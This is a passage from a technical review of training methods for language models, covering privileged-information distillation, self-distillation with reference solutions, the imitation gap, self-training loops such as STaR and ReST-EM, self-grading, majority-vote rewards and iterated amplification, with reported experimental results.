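For the teacher to help, it must learn quickly from the extra information, and the student must copy the teacher faster than it could learn alone. Suppose Cₛ is 10, Cₜ is 1 and there are 10,000 examples. Ignoring the remaining errors, the student's error is 0.1 when it learns alone. With the teacher, its error falls to 0.011 if α is ¾, but is 0.11 if α is ½, so the teacher doesn't help in that case.

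Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect α to exceed ½ in general, because soft labels contain more information than hard ones. Zhao and Zhu's theorem on soft labels supports this for a teacher and student that see the same input. When the teacher has privileged information, however, εₗ also includes the part of its answers that depends on what the student cannot see.

Their simulations show how much this matters. Each had 200 training examples with 50 ordinary features, and the privileged information differed:

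| What the teacher saw | Teacher | Student alone | Taught student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The features without the noise in the student's copy | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, different for every example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first two rows, the privileged information reveals something about the rule, which the student can apply to its own features. In the third row, it reveals the noise in each example, which the student cannot predict. Even a perfect student would be right only 75% of the time, because the noise is as large as the features. In the last row, no linear student could exceed about 58%, because nothing in x indicates which three features matter.

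The successes are also limited to small datasets. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues repeated the first simulation with more examples in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024). The taught student stayed at 95%, while the student trained alone rose from 87% with 200 examples to 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. In other published experiments, the advantage disappeared when they trained the ordinary model for longer or replaced the privileged information with a constant. On four real datasets, from fields such as online shopping and healthcare, none of the leading methods beat a model trained without privileged information.

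### A model that has seen the solution

With language models, privileged information can be text in the prompt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The student gets a mathematics problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and its prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to understand that solution and then solve the problem in its own way. The teacher generates no text and only scores the student's attempt, as in other on-policy distillation.

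The loss is the forward KL divergence, averaged over the positions in the student's attempts:

Loss = average of KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

Here qₜ are the probabilities the model gives with the solution in its prompt, and pₜ are those it gives without the solution. On the AIME 2025 competition, 50 updates with this loss raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 36.7% to 43.9%. The reverse divergence raised the score only to 37.5%.

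Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words dominated the divergence, so they capped how much each vocabulary token could add to it. Suppose the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 40% and the student gives it 1%, while the teacher gives a correct digit 50% and the student gives it 46%. Using natural logarithms, "wait" adds 1.48 to the divergence and the digit adds 0.04. With a cap of 0.05, the two count about equally. A capped term is also constant, so it no longer pushes the student directly towards the teacher's probability for "wait".

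Self-distillation used far fewer tokens than reinforcement learning. It made one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning made eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, or up to 125 times as much text. More than half of the reinforcement learning batches soon gave no signal because every attempt at a problem earned the same reward. After 100 updates, self-distillation had raised the smallest model's average on three competitions from 37.1 to 42.5, while reinforcement learning reached 37.7 at best.

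The larger models gained less. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 61.8 to 63.4, and a 4-billion-parameter model from 61.2 to 61.4. Both scored below the best results from reinforcement learning (64.0 and 62.7). Self-distillation scored highest at every size only when Zhao and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint, chosen by test score.

In these experiments, the teacher had another advantage besides the solution. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or first write out long reasoning in a "thinking mode". During training, the teacher had thinking mode switched on, while the student answered directly. The gains could therefore come from the solution, the thinking mode, or both.

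### Six versions of the same solution

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chow and colleagues separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the reasoning. They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six versions of each solution, all ending with the same answer, that ranged from the bare answer to the complete reasoning of the model that had solved the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the problems and tested it on 384 others with thinking mode on.

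The most important comparison was a control in which the teacher saw no solution. If this teacher had also been in the same mode as the student, the two would have started with identical probabilities and zero loss. Any early learning in the control therefore had to come from the difference in mode. In another control, the teacher saw the answer to a different problem.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain on test problems, 100 updates | Gain on competitions, 50 updates |
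|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | +1.80 | +4.07 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | +1.67 | +4.14 |
| Answer only | 13 | +2.41 | +3.73 |
| Central idea | 76 | +2.15 | +4.35 |
| Key steps | 284 | +2.80 | +3.61 |
| Polished solution | 526 | +3.10 | +4.91 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | +2.54 | +3.61 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | +2.38 | +2.29 |

The gains are in percentage points, from starting scores of 80.2% on the test problems and 36.8% on the competitions. More than half of the largest gain on the test problems occurred without any solution. The complete reasoning improved the student no more than the bare answer did, although it was almost 400 times as long.

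The polished solution did best, with an advantage of 1.30 points over no solution (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41). But with six versions tested, one could easily look good by chance, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. On the competition problems, the advantage was 0.83 points, with an interval that included zero.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a different model, SmolLM3-3B. After 50 updates, the student trained with the complete reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than the one trained without a solution, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. But when the same students answered directly at that same point, the one trained with the complete reasoning scored 10.6 points lower. By 100 updates, every student had fallen below its starting score on the first test. The loss was 2.2 points with the complete reasoning and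 5.3 without a solution.

The content of the solution did make some difference. Qwen scored about two points lower when the teacher saw a polished solution or key steps from another problem, matched for length, instead of those for the right problem. This difference remained statistically significant after correction, although each comparison used a single training run. An irrelevant solution may also distract the teacher, which would make the right solution seem more helpful than it is.

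In tests with thinking mode on, the kind of attempt the student wrote during training had a larger effect than the choice of solution. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with students that wrote long reasoning, using three of the solution versions. After 50 updates, these students' average score had fallen from 80.2% to 76.0%, while students that had answered directly averaged 83.6%. SmolLM3 showed the same pattern, falling from 82.2% to 78.0% with long reasoning and rising to 84.8% with direct answers. The cause is uncertain because several things changed at once. For example, the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which included all of a direct answer but only the start of a long one.

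Zhang and colleagues think the training makes existing abilities easier to use. The gains were largest on problems that the original model never solved in four direct answers but solved 62% of the time with thinking mode on. Zhang and colleagues also trained a student on Zhao and colleagues' original data and had it attempt each competition problem 12 times. The share of problems it solved by majority vote rose by 7.8 points, while the share it solved at least once fell by 7.8 points. The student had become more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but it could not solve a wider range of problems.

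### Other tests from 2026

In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, ran similar controls on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They switched the teacher's thinking mode on or off and gave it the right solution, no solution or the solution to another problem. These are the competition scores of Qwen3-8B when it answered directly, which it did with 19.3% accuracy before training:

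| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Thinking teacher | Direct-answer teacher |
|---|---|---|
| This problem's | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The whole gain came from the teacher's thinking mode, and it grew when the teacher did not have the solution. The students had learned to reason at length even when the prompt told them to answer directly. In up to 70% of attempts, students with thinking teachers wrote the marker that ends a thinking block, though no block was open. When tested with thinking mode on, all six students scored between 64.5% and 65.3%, compared with 63.1% before training.

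The two-point loss that Zhang and colleagues found from a wrong solution does not appear in this study. The difference could come from the models, the test problems or chance, but in both studies the solution mattered less than the thinking mode.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a self-distillation method by Hübotter and colleagues, in which the teacher sees one of the student's own successful attempts and any error messages from running its code. The original evaluation had used the same programming problems for training and testing. On separate test problems, self-distillation lowered three models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points after 200 updates, while reinforcement learning raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. On the training problems, self-distillation gained 17 to 18 points even when new tests checked the code, so the students had learned to solve those particular problems. It also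 learned faster than reinforcement learning at first, so a developer who looked only at early scores on the training problems would have preferred it.

To find out why self-distillation generalised poorly, the researchers compared the direction in which it changes the model's parameters with that of reinforcement learning. They prove that, for any single prompt, the two directions would be the same if the teacher's only change to the relative probabilities of the student's own answers were to multiply those of all correct answers by one fixed factor. Real teachers with solutions in their prompts did not behave this way. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the update's cosine similarity with the direction that would raise scores on new problems was 0.12 for reinforcement learning and about −0.16 for every version of self-distillation.

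The self-distillation updates were almost identical across runs, while the reinforcement learning updates varied widely. In terms of Menon and colleagues' bound, the privileged teacher removes noise and adds bias. However, the negative similarity describes only a very small first step, and the students with thinking teachers still improved greatly at direct answers.

Both teams cite other studies with related conclusions. Shrestha and Tessier also attribute the gains to the thinking mode. Nguyen and colleagues found that a teacher given the solution could not consistently distinguish the student's correct attempts from incorrect ones, and Harne and colleagues found that such a teacher favoured the solution in its prompt. But Xuyang Zhao and colleagues got better results from structured guidance than from complete solutions, so a more suitable form of privileged information may still help.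 All this evidence comes from fairly small models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

### The imitation gap

A student can also do badly because its teacher's behaviour makes sense only with the extra information. Suppose a prize worth 1 point is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The player can open a door at once or give up 0.1 points to look behind the doors first. A teacher that already knows the prize's location opens the correct door every time without looking and earns 1 point.

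The teacher knows which door wins, but the two doors look identical to the student. The teacher opens the left door in half of the demonstrations and the right door in the other half, so a student that imitates it as closely as possible chooses at random. That student wins half the time and earns 0.5 points on average. It could earn 0.9 by looking first, but it never learns to look because the teacher never does.

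In general, the student that minimises the average forward KL divergence is

student(a | x) = Σ over z of P(z | x) · teacher(a | x, z)

where a is an action, x is what both can see, and z is what only the teacher can see. Provodin and colleagues use the same average to define the ideal student in one branch of privileged-information research. The student can copy only the teacher's average over what is hidden, and the loss in performance from doing so is called the imitation gap. More demonstrations don't reduce it, since they only make the estimate of the average more precise. In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' bound, it is part of εₗ.

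On-policy training does not close the gap either. If the student looks first, the teacher gives that action a very low probability, so training discourages it. Reversing the KL divergence hardly helps. If the teacher gives 99.8% probability to the correct door and 0.1% to each other action, the best student looks 0.1% of the time under the forward divergence and about 1.6% of the time under the reverse divergence.

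A language model without the solution may need to stop and check its work, but a teacher with the solution in its prompt has little reason to write "wait" or "let me check". Zhang and colleagues confirmed that every version of the solution they tested made the teacher less likely to use such words. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which students of teachers given the solution stopped expressing doubt, wrote shorter reasoning and became less accurate.

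But they found this in both the training that helped and the training that did harm. When they removed or reduced the loss on those words in the training that helped, the students used them about as often as before and were no more accurate. So the missing doubt is not enough to explain the failures.

Mathematics also differs from the doors because the statement of a problem normally determines its answer, so unlimited computation could derive everything in the solution from the statement. The student lacks time or skill, and in principle it could learn to produce what its teacher saw, whereas no amount of skill would reveal which door hides the prize. A worked solution can therefore teach something lasting, but only if the student can learn a method from it that works on other problems.

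### Remedies from robotics

In robotics, the teacher often has information the student lacks. A simulator can give the teacher the exact friction of the ground and the position of every obstacle, while the real robot has only cameras and joint sensors. If the student can't tell two situations apart, it has to average the teacher's actions across them. One remedy is to give the student a memory. A walking robot can then estimate how slippery the ground is from how its feet moved over the last few steps, which narrows the range of situations it has to average over.

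Another approach combines imitation with a reward for the student's own results. In the door game, a student that always looks first differs from the nearly certain teacher by about 10 bits, and one that guesses differs by about 4, but looking earns 0.4 points more. Training therefore favours looking only if the penalty for disagreeing with the teacher is below about 0.067 points per bit. Some methods set this penalty separately for each situation and reduce it where the student consistently fails to match the teacher. The student then learns the first decision from the reward and copies the teacher once it has seen the prize.

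The developer can also penalize the teacher during training for doing what the student could not predict. The teacher will then learn to look first, even though it doesn't need to. This lowers the teacher's score from 1 to 0.9 but raises the student's from 0.5 to 0.9.

Alternatively, in an asymmetric actor-critic, the extra information goes to a critic, a model that estimates how good each action was without recommending any. A critic given the prize's location assigns opening the left door a value of 1 in half of the games and 0 in the other half. The average is 0.5, which is the action's value to a student that cannot see the prize. Looking has a value of 0.9 in every game, so the student learns to look, which is the best strategy and one that averaging the teacher's actions would lose.

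### Written principles

Rules for how a model should behave can also serve as privileged information. In context distillation, a model answers prompts with helpful text, such as these rules, in its context, and a copy trains on those answers without the text. The copy learns to act as if the text were still there. Zhao and colleagues describe this method as the closest in spirit to their own. The teacher usually writes the answers, which serve as hard labels, but it can also grade the student's attempts with soft labels.

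If the text is the same for every prompt, there is no imitation gap, because the sum over z has only one term and the average teacher is the teacher itself. For example, if the text is an instruction to ask about allergies before suggesting a recipe, the student can learn to do this from the prompts and answers alone, though it may still fail to apply the rule in situations that the training prompts did not cover. This reasoning does not apply to a worked solution, which changes with every problem.

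OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, also teaches the student to reason about the rules. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the company's written safety policy, and the model works out how the policy applies before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The student then trains on the reasoning and answers without the policy in its prompt, so it has to recall the relevant rules. During later reinforcement learning, a model with access to the policy scores the student's answers.

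People write the policy, but they do not have to write or label the training answers. The reasoning may also make the rules easier to learn, for the same reason that complete chains are easier to learn from than final answers in Joshi and colleagues' theory. Many rules could produce the same refusal, but the reasoning shows which one the teacher applied. However, if OpenAI changes the policy, it has to retrain the model or put the new rules in the prompt.

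The imitation gap returns if the teacher's context also contains facts about the particular case. Suppose a policy has one rule for adults and another for children, and only the teacher's context states each user's age. When nothing in the conversation reveals the age, the student will learn to apply an average of the two rules to everyone, and it will not learn to ask how old the user is.

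## What can a model gain from training on its own outputs?

In self-training, a model learns from answers it wrote itself. It has no larger teacher, and it sees only the question when writing the answers, unlike a self-teacher that is shown the solution. The limit set by the data-processing inequality therefore looks especially strict here.

A short calculation shows that plain copying achieves nothing. Suppose the model gives each answer y a probability p(y), and trains on answers drawn from those same probabilities. Write ∇ for the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. The average push on the parameters is then

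Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own answers, each sample pushes the model to make that answer more likely, but these pushes cancel on average because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any systematic improvement must come from a difference between the answers the model trains on and the answers it would ordinarily write. An external check, such as a test or a known answer, can create that difference by removing wrong attempts. The model can also select answers itself if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Even without selection, training may smooth out some of the noise in what the model has learned, which is a form of regularisation.

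### Keeping the attempts that pass a check

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop that many later methods share. The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a set of questions with known answers but no explanations. The model wrote out reasoning and an answer for every question, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. The researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and had the improved model attempt the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy levelled off.

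In this loop, the model can't learn from questions it never gets right. For those, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt, had the model write a justification, and trained it on the justification as if there had been no hint.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained to give answers directly, 68.8% with the loop, and 72.5% with the loop and hints. A model 30 times larger, trained only on answers, did about as well, at 73.0%. Direct training and the loop used the same 9,741 known answers, and the loop also needed just ten human-written explanations. On school word problems, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 10.7%, and the hints made almost no difference. The directly trained models wrote no reasoning, so part of the gain may come from working in steps rather than from self-training.

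On CommonsenseQA, checking the answer can let bad reasoning through. Each question has five options, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If a model reasoned soundly on half of the questions and guessed on the rest, 60% of its attempts would pass, and one in six of the passing attempts would be a lucky guess. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts produced more right answers with faulty reasoning, and that models trained on them were worse.

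In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop, called ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones. It also wrote 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming problems, which were checked with test cases. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and retrained the original model in every round.

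ReST-EM improved accuracy on new MATH problems by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.34 for a larger one. The larger model reached about 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so running more rounds helped a little more than sampling more solutions in one round. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy, probably because the model overfit a small set of problems.

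Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones. The first comparison was uneven because the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem and people usually supplied one. Singh and colleagues therefore selected about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once, and compared training on one human-written solution per question with training on one model-written solution per question. The model-written solutions still worked better. The full method, with more solutions and three rounds, did better again on the same questions, so quantity explains only part of the advantage. The researchers suspect that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would already write, which fits Ren and colleagues' results on familiar wording.

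The external check made this possible with very little extra human work. In each round on MATH, the program checked 240,000 solutions against the same 7,500 human-supplied answers. The check also makes it possible to collect correct solutions from an unreliable model. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 32 attempts will include at least one correct solution 81% of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 3%. The check can pick out a rare correct solution, but it can't supply a method that none of the attempts contain.

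How much the check contributes depends on how strict it is. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) measured this in code generation, using checks that run the program. Performance on new tasks improved roughly linearly as the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 25% to 100%. A strict check with 8 attempts per task gave better results than a looser one with 32, so the extra sampling was of little use when the check accepted too many faulty programs.

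Once a check has identified a model's correct attempts, the model can use them to grade its wrong attempts as well as copy them. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, take a problem that the model solves only some of the time. They show its shortest correct attempt to a copy of the model, which then grades the opening tokens of the longest wrong attempt. With this method and reinforcement learning combined, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on three mathematics competitions. That was 1.6 points more than with reinforcement learning alone and 0.8 points more than with Zhao and colleagues' method, whose teacher sees a reference solution. For smaller models, the reference solution worked better overall, perhaps because their own correct attempts are less reliable.

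### When the model does the checking

Many tasks have no answer key or test. The model can grade its own answers, but this helps only if the grades contain something that the answers do not. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the possible gain the generation-verification gap. When the grades serve as a filter, it is

gap = accuracy of the answers the grading keeps − accuracy of all the answers

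Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and when the model grades them, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the kept answers are right. The gap between this and the original 40% is 17 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict the grading was.

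Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of many sizes. The smallest models had almost no gap on mathematics, or a negative one, even when they solved a fair number of the problems. With some grading methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. But size was not enough for every task, as these results for the Qwen2 family show, with gaps in percentage points:

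| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Self-grading helps a model only if checking an answer is easier than producing one and the model is able to check. For a trivia question, the model needs the same remembered fact to answer and to grade, so a model that remembers it wrongly will usually approve its own mistake. Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but even with small four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models could check well enough to benefit. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% when its outputs were selected by its own grades.

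The gap also shrinks quickly when training repeats. Song and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each on its own filtered solutions to school word problems. The gap was close to zero after two or three rounds, and it shrank at about the same pace for every size. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the problems when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. This is probably because the model misclassified some rare correct answers as wrong, so the filter discarded them and training made them rarer.

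Some of the improvement in the first round came from learning the answer format that the test required, not from better judgement. This made two of the models more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Someone who only compared scores before and after training would have mistaken this for better mathematics.

Different ways of grading make somewhat different mistakes, so a developer can combine them. For the largest Qwen2 model, three grading methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points on word problems, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. Combining methods makes better use of the model's judgement, but it can't help with a fact the model has never learned.

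### Moving a search into the weights

A model can judge answers better than it writes them, even though the same parameters do both. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a difference in computation. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be intractable. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can miss an answer to which it would give a high probability.

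Suppose a model begins a solution with "Add" 60% of the time and "Multiply" 40% of the time. After "Add" it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete solution has a probability of 6%. After "Multiply" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it starts with "Add" and produces one of the 6% solutions. If it instead samples ten solutions at random and keeps the most probable, it finds the 36% solution 99% of the time. Training on solutions chosen this way teaches the model to start with "Multiply".

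Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. It adjusts the model's weights so that the model directly produces answers it could already find by sampling and choosing, and a later user gets the chosen answer without the search. The data-processing inequality still holds, as it does for Xu and colleagues' deciphered message, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

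The theory also shows how far sharpening can reach. Let C be the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the model gives its own best answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of sampled answers needed grows in proportion to

C · log(number of candidate models) / ε²

where ε is the share of prompts on which the trained model may still fail to favour the best answer. In the worst case, no method that samples a fixed number of answers per prompt can do much better. In the example, C is about 2.8. If the best answer had a probability of one in a million, C would be a million, and sampling would be hopeless in practice.

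"Best" here means most probable, and a probable answer can be wrong. To test whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and trained on the most probable one. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school word problems, relative to always picking the most probable next token. These results show that sharpening can work, but they probably overstate the usual gain, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best version saved during training.

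Selecting by probability also favours short answers, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. When GPT-3.5 selected its answers to word problems this way, drawing more samples sometimes lowered its accuracy, because the most probable answers left out the reasoning.

### Majority votes as training targets

A model can also use a majority vote over its own final answers as the training target. Zelikman and colleagues suggested this as a replacement for known answers.

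Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent attempts is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is about 68% when p is 0.6. If training makes single attempts as accurate as the vote, the model can vote again from its new starting point. When p is 0.4, the same procedure makes the model worse:

| Accuracy of one attempt at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
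|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

On a test split equally between these two kinds of question, average accuracy would stay at 50% throughout, although the model would become much more consistent. It would also become less likely to find the right answer to a 40% question in repeated attempts. At the start, at least one of five attempts is right 92% of the time, but after three rounds this falls to 22%. Voting over more attempts doesn't solve this problem, because the majority of 101 attempts at a 40% question is right only about 2% of the time.

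Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and every mistake gives a different number, two right answers out of five are enough to win, so the right answer wins at least 66% of the time. Voting therefore suits math problems with numerical answers better than yes-or-no questions. It doesn't help when a shared misconception leads most attempts to the same wrong number.

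Developers have since used majority votes as rewards in reinforcement learning without labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares these with rewards for the model's confidence in its own text, and shows mathematically that both sharpen the preferences the model started with. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method. When it fell depended mainly on the starting model, especially on whether it was confident about the right answers, and much less on the training setup.

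Some of their results don't fit the simple table above. Small training sets avoided the collapse, and training could improve reasoning even when the majority answers were wrong. In the table, the answers to each question change independently, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this connection between questions. Training on one question also shifts the answers to others, and the shared part of these shifts can build up until the model prefers certain answers regardless of the question. In its experiments, collapse became worse with more training questions. Removing one shared direction of change stopped the collapse in a simplified setting, but in a full neural network another shared direction replaced it and accuracy still suffered.

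He and colleagues found more lasting improvement when the reward came from tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce, though they call this evidence preliminary. It agrees with the sudoku results, where the largest models benefited because a completed grid can be checked definitively.

### Improving without choosing between answers

A model can also improve when nobody checks or ranks its outputs. In repeated self-distillation, one model learns from labelled data, a second model of the same design learns from the first model's predictions, a third learns from the second's, and so on. Only the first model sees the original labels. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains why early rounds can help and later rounds can do harm.

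They study the fitting of a curve to noisy points, with a preference for simple curves. Any such curve is a sum of patterns, some smooth and some jagged. Each fit multiplies the strength of a pattern by

d / (d + c)

where d is large for patterns that the fitting method favours, usually the smooth ones, and c measures how strongly the method prefers simple curves. If c stays at 0.5, these are the shares of each pattern that remain:

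| Pattern | First fit | After one self-distillation | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (d = 10) | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Intermediate (d = 1) | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Jagged (d = 0.1) | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

If the jagged patterns are mostly noise, the first rounds improve the curve. Later rounds also remove real structure, and the model underfits, becoming too simple to follow the data. In terms of Menon and colleagues' bound, each round reduces noise and adds bias.

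Mobahi and colleagues tested self-distillation by fitting a curve to noisy points from a sine wave, then repeatedly refitting it to its own outputs. The curve came closer to the true wave at first, then became too flat, and after four fits it collapsed to zero everywhere. In networks that classify small photographs, accuracy on new photographs similarly rose and then declined over more than ten rounds, while agreement with the original training labels fell. Stopping ordinary training early at the same training loss did not give the same test accuracy, so self-distillation is not equivalent to early stopping. The theory covers curve fitting with a squared error and describes real networks only approximately, but it correctly predicted the rise and fall in accuracy.

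In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) had six language models write one program per problem for about 10,000 problems, then trained each model on its own programs without testing any of them. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B-Instruct on new competition problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

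The calculation in which the pushes cancel applies to ordinary samples. For these programs, the researchers changed the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens during sampling, so the training data differed from what the models would normally write. They distinguish positions where only one token is right, such as a variable name that must match an earlier one, from positions where several tokens could start a good solution, such as the first line of a function. If a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a stray token at each position, a program of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Cutting the chance at each position to 0.01% lowers that figure to 10%.

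Lowering the temperature when the model is in use would also suppress stray tokens, but it would make the model use the same approach more often. Training on the altered samples seems to suppress stray tokens without reducing the variety of approaches. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted only the temperature of the original 30-billion-parameter model, its accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model also solved 54.1% of hard problems at least once in five attempts, compared with 31.1% for the original.

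Self-training therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers. ReST-EM, which relies on an external check, also increased the share of problems solved at least once, at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tested. Song and colleagues measured narrowing when the model's own grades determined which answers were kept. Apple's method doesn't grade the programs, so grading can't remove an unusual but correct one. However, five attempts are too few to rule out a loss among the rarest solutions.

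## When does an assisted human overseer need fewer human labels?

Many tasks have no test or answer key to filter a model's attempts. Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system. The results will take ten years to appear, and one person's overall impression of the plans would be a poor training target. A person with AI assistants might judge better. One copy of a model could estimate construction costs, another could look for risks, a third could work out which neighbourhoods each design serves badly, and the person would weigh their replies. In iterated amplification, the model then trains on the judgement the person reached with this help. The developer hopes that learning to split questions and combine replies takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task.

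### Copying a person who has help

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model in training, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of X. Another model, the human predictor H′, learns to imitate the person's part of the work. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer. A program records the whole exchange.
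2. H′ trains on these records, learning which subquestions H asks and how H turns the replies into an answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X trains on those questions and final answers, without the subquestions.

Only the first process takes human time. It has to continue throughout training because H′ must predict how H will react to X's replies, which change as X improves.

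At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts that X has learned to answer, and X trains on the results. X answers each question directly, so its method may be quite different from the one H used.

One of the test tasks, permutation powering, shows how this works. A permutation σ sends each of up to 64 items to a new place, like a fixed way of shuffling cards. The question is where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x), for k up to 63. H splits it with two rules:

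σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

For example, a permutation σ might send A to C, C to E, E to B, B to G, G to D, D to F and F to A. H never sees the whole permutation and can only look up where one application of σ sends a letter. To find σ⁵(A), H asks X for σ²(A), which is E, and then for σ²(E), which is G. H then looks up σ(G) and answers D.

Without X, working out the 63rd power by applying the rules repeatedly would take 63 look-ups. Once X can answer questions about the 31st power, H needs only two subquestions and one look-up for the 63rd power. Powers 2 and 3 need no help from X. The answers for powers 4 to 7 use the answers for powers 2 and 3, and after three more doublings X can handle powers up to 63.

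### Thousands of judgements instead of millions

Christiano and colleagues trained X on five such tasks and counted how often they had to consult H. In the expression task, X must find the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. In the wildcard task, it must sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
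| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Finding the label of a tree in a forest | 20,000 |
| Shortest path in a network | 24,000 |

A model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If ten million is the low end of that range, amplification used at least 400 times fewer expert judgements on every task. At one minute each, a person would need about 167,000 hours to give ten million answers and 400 hours to make 24,000 judgements.

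The method reduced only the number of human judgements, not the amount of data X needed. X took somewhat more training steps than the model that had the correct answers, and each question took about twice as much computation. To produce one training answer, the program ran H′ and X between 3 and 10 times each. X then trained on that answer about 10 times, so producing the answers took about as long as training on them.

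Even those were hypothetical, because H was a short program written by the researchers. The experiments therefore show that the training can be stable and that H′ can learn a simple rule from a few thousand examples. They provide no evidence that people can split up real problems, or that a model can learn the less tidy ways people would do it. Christiano and colleagues make both points, and expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

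The comparison may also overstate how much the assistance contributes, because the directly trained model saw only final answers. In Joshi and colleagues' theory, a student that sees the working behind each answer can need far fewer examples, and H's records are a kind of working. Training a model on complete worked solutions would have separated the effect of the assistance from the effect of seeing the working, but the researchers report no such run.

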